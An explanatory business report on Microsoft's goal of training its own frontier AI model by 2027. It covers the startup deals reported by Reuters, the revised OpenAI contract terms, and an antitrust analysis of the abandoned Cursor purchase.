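# Microsoft's plan to build its own frontier AI model by 2027, and the startup deals meant to help

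## The goal and the May 2026 report

By 2027, Microsoft plans to train its own general-purpose AI models that rank with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude. The head of its AI division gave that target date in an April 2026 interview. Microsoft has sold AI to businesses and consumers for years, but has relied largely on OpenAI's models. The two have been partners since 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, then a little-known research lab. On 13 May, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Microsoft eyeing startup deals for life after OpenAI* (2026) that Microsoft was looking for AI startups to buy, partly to help it reach the 2027 goal.

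A frontier model is a general-purpose model about as capable as the best that exist at the time. Microsoft AI (MAI) is the division responsible for building one at Microsoft, and its models' names begin with MAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the research lab DeepMind in 2010 and joined Microsoft in 2024, runs the division. Copilot is Microsoft's family of AI assistants, including those in its Office programs and GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, which rents computing power to other companies. Those customers use AI models from Microsoft and other developers through a part of Azure called Foundry.

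### What Reuters reported

The agency based its story on unnamed people familiar with the matter. It gave the number of sources for each claim, and those numbers vary widely.

| Claim | People Reuters cited |
|---|---|
| Microsoft was looking for AI startups to buy, to prepare for a future independent of OpenAI | Five |
| Purchases could add AI talent and help deliver a cutting-edge model by 2027 | Three |
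| Microsoft had weighed buying Cursor, whose software generates code | Four |
| It backed away because it expected trouble with regulators, given its ownership of GitHub Copilot | Three |
| It was in talks with Inception, a small startup from a Stanford University team | Three |
| Rival bidders, notably Elon Musk's SpaceX, were competing hard for such deals | Two |
| SpaceX had courted Inception too | Three |
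| Inception had hired a bank and wanted more than $1 billion | One |
| Any purchase would add to work under way inside Microsoft, including that of Suleyman's teams | One |

The search for deals has the best support. The link between the search and the 2027 goal has less support. It comes from three people, who said only that the deals *could* help. Nobody in the story claimed that Microsoft would miss its target without them. According to the one person cited in the last row, the purchases would supplement an existing programme, which is a more modest role than the headline suggests.

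Microsoft did not confirm any of this. Two days later, MT Newswires' update *Microsoft Explores AI Startup Deals as It Broadens Strategy Beyond OpenAI* (2026) added only that the company had declined to comment. Cursor and Inception also declined, and SpaceX did not immediately respond.

Microsoft was pursuing startup deals at an expensive time. AI researchers could easily command tens of millions of dollars in pay, Reuters reported, and startup valuations were soaring as investors competed for stakes in promising technology. At the top end, VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches 3 new AI models in direct shot at OpenAI* put reported packages at Meta at $100 million to $200 million for a single researcher. Suleyman had criticised that approach the previous December as hiring many individuals without quite making them a team. Part of a startup's appeal may be that its team has already worked together.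 But Microsoft was bidding against SpaceX, which had bought Musk's AI company xAI in February and announced a deal with Cursor shortly after Microsoft walked away.

### The goal in Microsoft's own words

On 6 November 2025, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence team, the group inside Microsoft AI that trains its large models and that the startups were meant to strengthen. Goldman and Kahn (2025) explained in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that an earlier contract with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from this kind of research and capped the size of the models it could train. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, and Goldman and Kahn thought the word was, for now, better marketing than science. The team's more immediate, practical task was what Suleyman called a "self-sufficiency effort", meaning that Microsoft should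 be able to build leading models without depending on a supplier, while keeping its early access to OpenAI's best work.

Suleyman gave more than one estimate that week of how long Microsoft would need to reach the frontier. He told Axios, in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, that it would be "a good year or two" before the team was producing frontier models. He acknowledged to Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft would need several years to be fully on the path to developing the "absolute frontier" of research.

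In March 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, handed the Copilot products to another manager so that Suleyman could concentrate on models. *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, which contains memos from both men about the change, gives an even longer timeline. In it, Suleyman promised to "deliver world class models for Microsoft over the next 5 years" and told staff that a long-term plan for the computing power needed was now settled.

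The 2027 target that was later reported worldwide appeared on 2 April 2026 in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026). In the interview, Suleyman said "We must deliver the absolute frontier" and "Certainly by 2027, the objective is to really get to state-of-the-art". The aim covered models that take in or produce text, images and audio.

"By 2027" could mean by 31 December 2026 or by the end of 2027, and "by next year", the phrase that both Bloomberg and Reuters used, has the same ambiguity. The forecast from the previous November favours the later date, since a year or two from then runs from November 2026 to November 2027, and "a good year" usually means more than one. Suleyman also called the goal an objective, which is weaker than a promise, even though he said "certainly". In the same week, he told VentureBeat that Nadella had laid out a plan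 for self-sufficiency over "the next 2, 3, 4 years". These statements fit together most naturally if 2027 was the date for the first models to reach the frontier, within a programme meant to run to about 2030.

The meaning of "cutting-edge" is less clear. Suleyman's own terms were "state-of-the-art" and "the absolute frontier", both stricter than the journalists' paraphrase. He also spoke of several kinds of model, whereas the May story described a single cutting-edge model. This matters because some kinds are much easier to build than others. On the day of the interview, Microsoft released three specialised models, for transcribing speech, generating voices and making images. By Microsoft's own measurements, the transcription model made fewer errors on average across 25 languages than any rival. Suleyman told VentureBeat that ten people built the audio model and fewer than ten built the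 image model, and he ranked Microsoft as a top-three lab behind OpenAI and Google. VentureBeat was less enthusiastic, noting that a competitive general language model is far more complex and needs far more data and computing, and that Suleyman had yet to deliver one at Microsoft.

By the end of 2026, Microsoft's leaders were describing the target differently. On 7 December Suleyman said Microsoft was two or perhaps three months behind the frontier, and deliberately so, because staying at the very front costs too much, according to 财联社's *不追求最前沿！微软AI负责人：落后顶尖模型三个月是刻意为之* (2026), a Chinese news report. In November Nadella had similarly called three to six months behind a very good place to be, because Microsoft could use its computing power efficiently and still earn money from OpenAI's models. Since customers can already get the leading models through Azure, Suleyman saw no need to chase the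 absolute frontier. In April he had used nearly the same phrase for what Microsoft *must* deliver. Cost can be a good reason to change a target, but the December standard is easier than the one Microsoft first set.

### What building such a model involves

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its parameters are numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how probable each possible next token is. More parameters generally allow a model to be more capable but also make it more expensive. Researchers told Reuters that some of the most advanced labs were building models with around 10 trillion parameters in May 2026, up from about 1 trillion three years earlier.

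Training happens in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes huge amounts of text, images and other material, and its parameters are repeatedly adjusted to make it slightly better at predicting what comes next. This takes a lot of expensive hardware, often for months. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage convincingly but is awkward to use. If a user types in a question, it may well produce five more questions, because it has not yet been trained to answer.

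The model learns this in post-training. Engineers show it examples of good answers, then let it attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust its parameters to favour whatever scored well. The second method, reinforcement learning, works best where success is easy to check, as in mathematics or programming. Office work seldom has a clear right answer. In *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*, Suleyman told Semafor that his approach is to build simulated workplaces that function as games, giving messy business processes a score the model can improve on.

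A reasoning model learns in post-training to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. The extra tokens take time and cost money, but they tend to improve results on difficult problems. A strong base model is therefore promising but unfinished. Its makers can measure how well it predicts text, though its usefulness to a programmer or an accountant depends heavily on the post-training still to come.

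Many of the largest models have two parameter counts because they use a design called a mixture of experts. Parts of the network are divided into many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The total count includes every parameter in the model, while the active count includes only those used for a given token. MAI-Base-2, a base model that Microsoft announced in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 80 billion active ones, according to 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). Each token therefore uses a little under 3% of the model's parameters. This takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary model with 80 billion parameters, but the machines that run MAI-Base-2 must keep all 2.8 trillion in memory.

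The source of the 10 trillion figure did not specify whether it meant total or active parameters. It is almost certainly the total, since a model with 10 trillion active parameters would be extremely slow and expensive to run. If so, MAI-Base-2 is somewhat more than a quarter of the size of the largest models then in preparation. Size is only a rough guide to ability, however, because a smaller model with better data or longer training can outperform a larger one.

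A developer can catch up faster through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This gives the new model much of the stronger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Semafor credited the method with enabling Chinese firms such as DeepSeek to produce free counterparts to the leading American models. Suleyman refuses to allow it at Microsoft. When his division released seven models in June, Suleyman (2026) wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that all of them had started from scratch with "zero distillation". This policy makes catching up slower and more expensive, but it also makes any success stronger evidence that Microsoft can build such models independently, because a distilled model can score well while its makers still depend on whoever trained the original.

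### Three tests of success

"Cutting-edge" has no agreed meaning, so this report separates three things Microsoft might achieve by 2027. It could achieve any one of them without the others.

**Parity on general benchmarks.** A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. To pass, a Microsoft model would have to score about as well as the best models available at the same date, across a broad range of work such as mathematics, coding and scientific questions. The terms Suleyman used in April, "state-of-the-art" and "absolute frontier", imply this same-date comparison. In June 2026 he told Semafor that Microsoft was "neck and neck" with what had been the state of the art a few months earlier. That was quick progress for a young team, but it doesn't meet the test, since every lab that keeps improving eventually matches its rivals' old models. Suleyman's December estimate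 of a gap of two or three months also means that Microsoft had not yet met it.

Parity in Microsoft's own products means that a Microsoft model does the work inside Excel, Teams or GitHub Copilot as well as a partner's model would, preferably for less money. This was always part of the plan. In the March memos, Nadella and Suleyman both wanted models that would cut the cost of running AI services, and Nadella wrote of "real product impact". It is also an easier standard, since a model can be excellent at spreadsheets and ordinary at everything else. Suleyman reported in June that a version of Microsoft's model tuned for Excel matched OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and was up to ten times more efficient. Nadella has since argued in an essay that most buyers should think the same way and ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before they pick a model. *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence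 essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the essay in December.

Usage alone would be poor evidence that Microsoft's models have reached parity in products, because Microsoft does much of the choosing of models within its own products. Suleyman told Semafor that adoption and benchmark scores are closely linked, at least for the top labs, which is plausible where customers choose freely. Microsoft can also decide which tools its staff use. Shortly before the June release, it told some divisions that they would lose access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and should use Copilot. People familiar with the decision said the motives included token costs and the wish to improve Microsoft's own technology. A rise in the use of Microsoft's models could reflect such policies as much as quality, so comparing models on the same tasks would give better evidence.

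**The ability to train at the largest scale without help** comes closest to what Microsoft means by self-sufficiency. In June, eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) quoted Suleyman telling an interviewer that the aim was to "be able to train our own models at the absolute frontier". In April he had told VentureBeat that, "if Microsoft ever needs it", the company should be able to supply state-of-the-art models and be "completely independent". Help here would include distilling another lab's model or building on its technology under licence. It would not include buying a startup, once the staff and their methods were in-house, or buying chips from Nvidia, on which most of the industry relies.

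In June Suleyman expected the computing power behind frontier models to increase another thousandfold within three years, so a lab that can train at the largest scale in 2026 may be unable to in 2028 unless it keeps spending. Microsoft could remain a few months behind on benchmarks and still meet its goal, provided the lag was a choice, which outsiders will find hard to verify. In *微软放弃模型竞速，高管称“追求前沿模型能力需付出极高代价”* (陆, 2026), Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist, said the talk of deliberate lag had a real basis in cost but also involved a good deal of strategic packaging. He also warned that if the gap becomes permanent, Microsoft's engineers may fall behind in pre-training and in making models behave as intended, and catching up later would be considerably harder.

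## The contract with OpenAI

Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI did not allow it to build its own frontier model. The two companies rewrote the contract that month and again on 27 April 2026, sixteen days before Reuters reported Microsoft's search for startups. Microsoft can now train large models with few restrictions, and OpenAI can sell its models through Microsoft's competitors. Most public information about the terms comes from the companies' short announcements and Microsoft's securities filings, so some details remain unclear.

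The table below compares the main terms. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly an AI system as capable as a person at most mental work. An API is a connection that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

| | Before October 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Microsoft could use | OpenAI's technology, exclusively, until AGI | Models and products through 2032, even after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Models and products through 2032, but not exclusively |
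| What Microsoft could build | Smaller models only; no AGI research | Any model, with a computing limit if it used OpenAI's technology | No announced change |
| What OpenAI could sell on other clouds | Not its API | Some products, but its API only to US national security customers | Everything, though new products normally reach Azure first |
| Who paid whom | Microsoft invested; OpenAI bought computing; each paid the other a share of revenue | As before, plus a promise by OpenAI to buy $250 billion more of Azure services | Microsoft stopped sharing revenue; OpenAI's payments run through 2030, up to a cap |

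### The exclusive partnership, 2019 to 2025

The partnership had been exclusive since Microsoft's first investment, $1 billion in 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI needed far more computing power than a small research lab could afford, and Microsoft's cloud service could supply it. In return, Microsoft could build OpenAI's models into its own products. Microsoft invested again in 2021 and much more in 2023, eventually promising a total of $13 billion.

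In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) listed which terms of its contract with OpenAI would continue and which would change. Under the old terms, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), meaning the models and the technology behind them, and OpenAI's API ran only on Azure. Microsoft also had a right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI had to give it the chance to supply new capacity before turning to another provider. In January 2025, that right had replaced a stricter arrangement under which Azure was OpenAI's only cloud.

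OpenAI paid Microsoft for computing and gave it a share of its revenue, while Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of some of its own revenue. Press reports have put OpenAI's revenue share at 20%, but neither company has publicly confirmed that figure.

### The limit on Microsoft's own models

Microsoft also accepted restrictions on its own research. Reuters described these as a ban on building a competing foundation model, a large general-purpose model that can be adapted to many uses. Goldman and Kahn, who interviewed Suleyman, reported that besides the ban on AGI research, there was a limit on the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a business as large as Microsoft.

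They wrote that the contract measured the ceiling in FLOPS, or calculations per second, and that this roughly approximated the cumulative computing used in training. But calculations per second measure a machine's speed, not the total work it does. The ceiling almost certainly applied to the total, because a limit on speed alone would have let Microsoft train a model of any size by taking longer.

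A common rule of thumb estimates that total from the size of the model and the amount of text:

*training calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, for example, takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. If that were the limit, Microsoft could double the parameters only by halving the training text, so it could not match a lab that was free to increase both. Goldman and Kahn did not give the actual limit, so it is unclear how far below the frontier Microsoft had to stay.

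The restrictions left a fair amount of room for other work. Axios reported that Microsoft had been developing smaller language models and systems for images and voice, and Windows Report's *Mustafa Suleyman Says Microsoft Now Free to Chase AGI* also mentioned post-training. Reuters's description is therefore too broad if it means every language model, but it fits well if the emphasis is on "competing", because a model that must stay small can be useful without threatening OpenAI's best.

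The ban on developing AGI was due to last through 2030, according to one person familiar with the contract, whom Business Insider cited in a report excerpted by the news aggregator Briefly. That date is less certain than the ban itself. If it is right, and the computing ceiling lasted as long, the old contract would have kept Microsoft from training a frontier model until after 2030, and Microsoft now hopes to have one by 2027. Suleyman's team had already been working towards self-sufficiency for about a year before November 2025, so some of the preparation happened under the old contract.

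### The AGI clause

The old contract could also have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's newest work. Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted only until OpenAI achieved AGI, and its licence did not cover later models. OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had been achieved, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

This was a serious weakness in Microsoft's position. There is no agreed test for AGI, so the decision depended heavily on the judgement of people who ran the company that stood to benefit. If they declared AGI, Microsoft would have lost access to new models just as they became most valuable, and the research ban could have stopped it from building a replacement. Even if OpenAI never made the declaration, the possibility gave it leverage in any negotiation.

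The October 2025 revision weakened the clause in two ways. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. More importantly, Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not define those guardrails.

A verified declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, the requirement that OpenAI's API run on Azure, and revenue sharing. On Microsoft's earnings call the next day, Nadella said these terms would continue "until AGI or through 2030", but the announcement gave no final date for them.

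Six months later, most of these consequences no longer applied. The April 2026 revision ended exclusivity outright, and OpenAI's revenue payments now continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress. Under the published terms, AGI could still affect Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods and the computing limit on models built with OpenAI's technology. Both provisions come from the October agreement, and the April announcement did not mention either.

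### What each side gained in October 2025

The most important change for the 2027 goal was that Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other companies. Nine days later, Suleyman announced the Superintelligence team. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, linked Microsoft's freedom to compete with OpenAI to a contract the two had "just" rewritten, but Microsoft had by then held the main permission for more than seven months.

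The one remaining limit applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone had declared it. The resulting models would then be subject to computing thresholds. Microsoft described these as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train leading models at the time, so they were unlikely to restrict a first frontier model. But the computing used to train leading models has been growing quickly, and a fixed threshold that looked high in October 2025 could become restrictive within a few years.

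That gives Microsoft a contractual reason to train its models from scratch. The threshold, as the companies described it, would not apply to a model that used none of OpenAI's technology. Suleyman has presented his refusal to use distillation mainly as a matter of independence, but it may also exempt Microsoft's models from the threshold.

OpenAI gained the right to develop some products with other companies, provided that any APIs among them ran on Azure. It could also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, if they met certain capability criteria. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, along with any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware. Microsoft also backed OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

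In exchange, Microsoft received the longer licence, the freedom to compete and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. This was a good trade for a company planning its own models, because Microsoft gave up some control over where OpenAI did business but removed the obstacles most likely to stop it from building a substitute.

### How exclusivity ended in April 2026

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud service, AWS, was to become the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. Marketing Edge reported that this created legal tension with Microsoft, whose agreement with OpenAI still gave Azure exclusive rights. When OpenAI announced new funding and partners, it and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the terms announced in October had not changed.

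The contract changed on 27 April, when Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could now offer all its products through any cloud provider. Azure remained OpenAI's primary cloud and would get new products first, unless Microsoft was unable to support them and chose not to. Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud. The amendment therefore partly formalised what OpenAI was already doing.

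Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's technology through 2032, but OpenAI could now license the same technology to others. Microsoft could still use it as before, including in Copilot. The licence lost commercial value because businesses no longer had to use Azure to get OpenAI's models.

Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, which should let it keep more of the income from selling OpenAI's models. OpenAI continued to pay Microsoft at the same rate, but only until the total reached an undisclosed cap. In return for accepting the cap, Microsoft got payments that a declaration of AGI could no longer stop.

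These appear to have been the latest terms in early December 2026, since neither company had announced another revision.

### How much Microsoft has invested and earned

Microsoft promised to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, and news reports often give that figure as the amount it has invested. By 31 March 2026, Microsoft had paid $11.8 billion and held about 27% of OpenAI, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), which discusses Microsoft's quarterly filing. Three months later, it had paid $11.9 billion and held about 25%, according to its annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026). It still had about $1.1 billion to pay.

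Microsoft's stake has shrunk because OpenAI keeps issuing shares to new investors. It fell from 32.5% before OpenAI's recent funding rounds to about 27% in October 2025. That stake was worth about $135 billion, which valued OpenAI at around $500 billion. Nadella said at the time that Microsoft had "roughly 10Xed" its investment, though the gain was on paper because Microsoft still held the shares.

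Microsoft's accounts show a much smaller value. Microsoft uses the equity method, under which an investor records its part of a company's gains and losses instead of the market price of its shares. At the end of June 2026, all of Microsoft's investments under this method, including OpenAI, totaled $12.0 billion. Microsoft recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, after a loss of $4.8 billion the year before. Most of the gain came from OpenAI's restructuring, which left Microsoft with a smaller percentage of a company with more assets. Under accounting rules, the difference counted as income.

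OpenAI is also one of Microsoft's largest customers. The annual report gives revenue from OpenAI of $24.1 billion for the year, including revenue-share payments. Much of this was OpenAI's bill for computing, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. Microsoft has to buy chips and run data centres to provide that computing, so its profit from OpenAI must be much lower. The Next Web also reported an estimate that OpenAI accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, but this is uncertain because it rests on an assumption about how fast Microsoft's whole AI business, including revenue from OpenAI, had grown.

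Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is rising quickly. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. The average over the previous financial year was about $6 billion a quarter. In the September quarter, Microsoft made more from OpenAI than from either Xbox or search and advertising.

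Testimony has put Microsoft's total spending on the partnership at more than $100 billion. At most $13 billion of that is the promised investment. Most of the rest presumably went to building and running computing capacity for OpenAI. Microsoft can recover some of this money, since OpenAI pays for computing and the data centres can be used for other customers. Still, the total shows how much of Microsoft's spending has depended on one partner.

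### What Microsoft keeps without its own model

Even if Microsoft never builds a frontier model, it would still have access to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, five years after its own target date. Under the October agreement, these rights covered the models' architecture, their weights (the trained parameters), and the code for running and fine-tuning them. With these, Microsoft can run the models on its own machines and adapt them to its products.

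Under the October agreement, Microsoft loses access to OpenAI's research IP sooner than to its released models. Research IP covers the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop models, as well as models it intends only for research or internal use. Microsoft's access to it ends in 2030, or earlier if the expert panel verifies AGI. If OpenAI kept its strongest system to itself after 2030, Microsoft would apparently have no right to it, though its licence to released models would still be in force.

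OpenAI's revenue-share payments also stop after 2030, or earlier if they reach the cap. Microsoft's shares in OpenAI do not expire, although its percentage ownership may continue to fall. The announcements do not specify whether, after 2032, Microsoft could keep running models it already has or would have to remove them from its products.

This supports a case that Microsoft does not need its own frontier model. It already has access to some of the best models and owns about a quarter of the company that makes them. Training a competitor would cost a great deal and might produce something no better. If OpenAI does well, Microsoft earns money as a shareholder and a cloud provider. It also no longer has to worry that a vote by OpenAI's board will end its access. Suleyman called the October terms "a best-of-both environment" because Microsoft could work closely with OpenAI and pursue its own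 research. *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman says superintelligence is near, but Microsoft must stand alone*, The Executive Brief's summary of a later interview, also reports him stressing that Microsoft can still "buy and license" OpenAI's models.

The main argument against relying on the licence is that it expires. Unless the companies extend it, Microsoft will have to negotiate a new licence by the end of 2032, and its position will be weak if Copilot and Azure still depend on OpenAI's models and it has nothing to replace them with. OpenAI will have other clouds to sell through by then, and could raise its price or refuse to renew. A good in-house model would help in that negotiation even if Microsoft preferred to keep using OpenAI's.

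Microsoft also cannot wait until 2031 to start. Suleyman has said that it will take several years to build a team that can do frontier research, and the team will need experience with smaller models before it trains the largest ones. The work is more pressing because Microsoft's research rights end earlier, in 2030. Until then, it can learn from OpenAI's methods, although using them in its own models could make those models subject to the computing threshold. Afterwards, it will have to rely on what its own researchers know. And because Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, OpenAI's models already do less to distinguish its products from those of its competitors.

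Microsoft has a stronger reason to build its own model over the long term, but that does not explain why it chose 2027. Its access to OpenAI's models is secure through 2032, so it could miss its target by a year or two without losing the technology its products use. Under the contract, 2030 would be a more natural target, because the research rights end that year. Suleyman's longer programme is also due to finish around then, on the timelines he gave in March and April.

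## Cursor, the purchase Microsoft abandoned

Microsoft considered buying Cursor but dropped the idea in spring 2026 without making a formal bid, Quartz (2026) reported, citing CNBC. SpaceX bought the company instead, for $60 billion. Cursor was a much bigger business than Inception, the other startup Reuters named, but only some of its assets would have helped Microsoft train a frontier model.

### What Cursor made

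Cursor is a program for writing software with the help of AI, made by Anysphere, a San Francisco startup that most people also call Cursor. When the program launched in 2023, it mainly suggested the next few lines of code. By 2026, a programmer could give a whole job to an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, reading and changing files and running commands.

Cursor's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, grew from zero to $2 billion in three years, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft is quietly shopping for an OpenAI replacement*. In April PitchBook (2026) put its daily users at more than a million. Futurum's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* (2026) noted that they worked at more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Investors valued Cursor at almost $30 billion at the end of 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported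 talks to raise another $2 billion at a valuation of $50 billion.

Customers could run Cursor on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but OpenAI and Anthropic also sold competing coding tools, Codex and Claude Code. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* estimates that Claude Code overtook Cursor in annualised revenue in late 2025. Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority.

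That model was Composer. Cursor released the second version in March 2026. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its researchers started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 1.04 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones. They continued its pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct, concise code. A penalty for long attempts rose steeply at first and then levelled off, which taught the model to finish easy jobs quickly without discouraging it from working longer on hard ones.

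Cursor judged the result comparable to the best systems on public coding tests. In May it released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi base, and The Decoder reported that the model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two coding benchmarks at a fraction of their price. One of those benchmarks was Cursor's own, but the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked the model third on its index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

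### What Microsoft could have gained

Cursor's engineers would have helped the 2027 plan most. They had run reinforcement learning on a model with a trillion parameters and built the systems that make this practical, in which some machines generate attempts while others update the model. A team that can do this for code can do much of the same work in other subjects. Morningstar's *SpaceX* later made a similar point about SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, predicting that it would bring in people who could quickly refine Musk's Grok models for coding.

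The engineers had less to offer on pre-training, since Composer 2 and 2.5 both began with another company's base model. Cursor's own research suggests that good post-training adds to a strong base model but doesn't replace one. Its team gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of extra pre-training on code, then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards afterwards. Microsoft also couldn't have used Composer itself as a shortcut without breaking Suleyman's policy of training from scratch.

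Cursor also had records of what programmers ask AI to do, which suggestions they keep and what they change. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described giving new versions of a model to users, turning their responses into rewards and training on the results. Such records are hard to replace because ordinary requests differ so much from benchmark questions. In a test Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, the typical task required changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. But the task descriptions were shorter, at about 390 characters, compared with at least 1,185 in the public benchmarks.

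Cursor's records would improve a frontier model's post-training for programming, an important area, but would do little for its knowledge of medicine or law. Microsoft could also gather similar evidence from GitHub Copilot, so the purchase would have added to a supply it already had.

Cursor's customers would have given Microsoft revenue, a steady flow of new requests to learn from, and another popular product in which to use its own coding models. But they would not have helped to train a model directly, and their value would have had more to do with Microsoft's position in programming tools than with reaching the frontier by 2027.

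### Why Microsoft backed away

Microsoft abandoned the purchase because it owned GitHub Copilot and regulators might object, Reuters reported. Price may also have played a part. SpaceX offered $60 billion, which PitchBook calculated was 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue. But none of the people Reuters cited gave price as the reason.

US law prohibits a purchase that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice before closing most large deals. The 2026 notification threshold is generally $133.9 million, according to Mondaq, and a purchase of Cursor would have far exceeded it. Either agency can investigate a deal and ask a court to stop it.

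The agencies explain how they judge mergers in guidelines that they published in 2023. These do not bind courts, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) pointed out, though judges have often cited earlier editions. The section on direct competitors, US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of how far a few companies dominate a market. To calculate it, one squares each company's percentage share and adds the results:

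*HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, while five equal companies score 5 × 20² = 2,000. If companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*.

The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either of these is true:

- the index after the merger is above 1,800
- the merged company's share is above 30%

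The companies can try to rebut the presumption with other evidence, but they need stronger evidence the further the figures are above the thresholds.

The result depends heavily on which products count as part of the market. The market shares below are invented to show how the same purchase could fail both tests in a narrow market and pass them in a wider one.

| | Only AI tools inside code editors | All AI coding tools |
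|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 35% | 10% |
| Cursor | 25% | 8% |
| Other companies | Four with 10% each | 25%, 20%, 12%, and five with 5% each |
| HHI before the merger | 2,250 | 1,458 |
| Increase | 2 × 35 × 25 = 1,750 | 2 × 10 × 8 = 160 |
| HHI after the merger | 4,000 | 1,618 |
| Combined share | 60% | 18% |
| Presumed illegal? | Yes, on both tests | No |

### Was the fear justified?

Revenue estimates, a rough guide to the real market, mostly support Microsoft's fear. Sacra put Claude Code's revenue at $2.5 billion a year in February 2026 and Codex's at $1 billion in January. With Cursor at about $2 billion, the three products earned about $5.5 billion a year, of which Cursor had 36%. Adding Copilot's revenue to both Cursor's and the total could only raise that share, so if these four products were the whole market, Microsoft would have passed the 30% threshold whatever Copilot earned.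 The index would also have risen by more than 100 points if Copilot earned more than about $80 million a year, which is very likely.

Other coding tools would have to be large to reduce that share much. If Copilot earned $1 billion, for example, the rest of the market would have to earn more than $3.5 billion to bring the combined share below 30%. This is only a rough check, because the estimates come from slightly different months and may not measure revenue in the same way.

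Microsoft was also a large shareholder in OpenAI, the maker of Codex, so an agency could have argued that it already had an interest in one of Cursor's main competitors. Microsoft also made Visual Studio Code, the editor whose internal software Cursor relied on, and other companies might have feared that it would favour Cursor over competing tools.

Microsoft's lawyers could reasonably have defended the deal by pointing to the number of rivals, including two from companies that also build frontier models, and to how quickly market positions change. Claude Code overtook Cursor within a few years of Cursor's launch. Switching between tools also seems fairly easy. According to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese report on Cursor's later renaming, SpaceX's terminal tool could import a user's Claude Code settings and continue sessions begun in Claude Code or Codex. If customers can switch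 this easily, a company with a large market share has less power to raise prices.

The political climate might also have helped. The Global Legal Post described the current federal enforcers as pragmatic and "deal-friendly". But they had chosen to keep the 2023 guidelines, so the thresholds that worried Microsoft still applied.

No authority ruled on the question, because Microsoft never filed a deal. On these figures, an investigation looks very likely, but a court order blocking the purchase is much less certain. Even a successful defence could have come too late for the 2027 goal. A long investigation would have kept the two companies' engineers from working as one team, and some of them might have left before it ended. Microsoft could accept that risk for a product it planned to own for decades, but the risk made Cursor a poor way to speed up a model due the following year.

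### How SpaceX bought it

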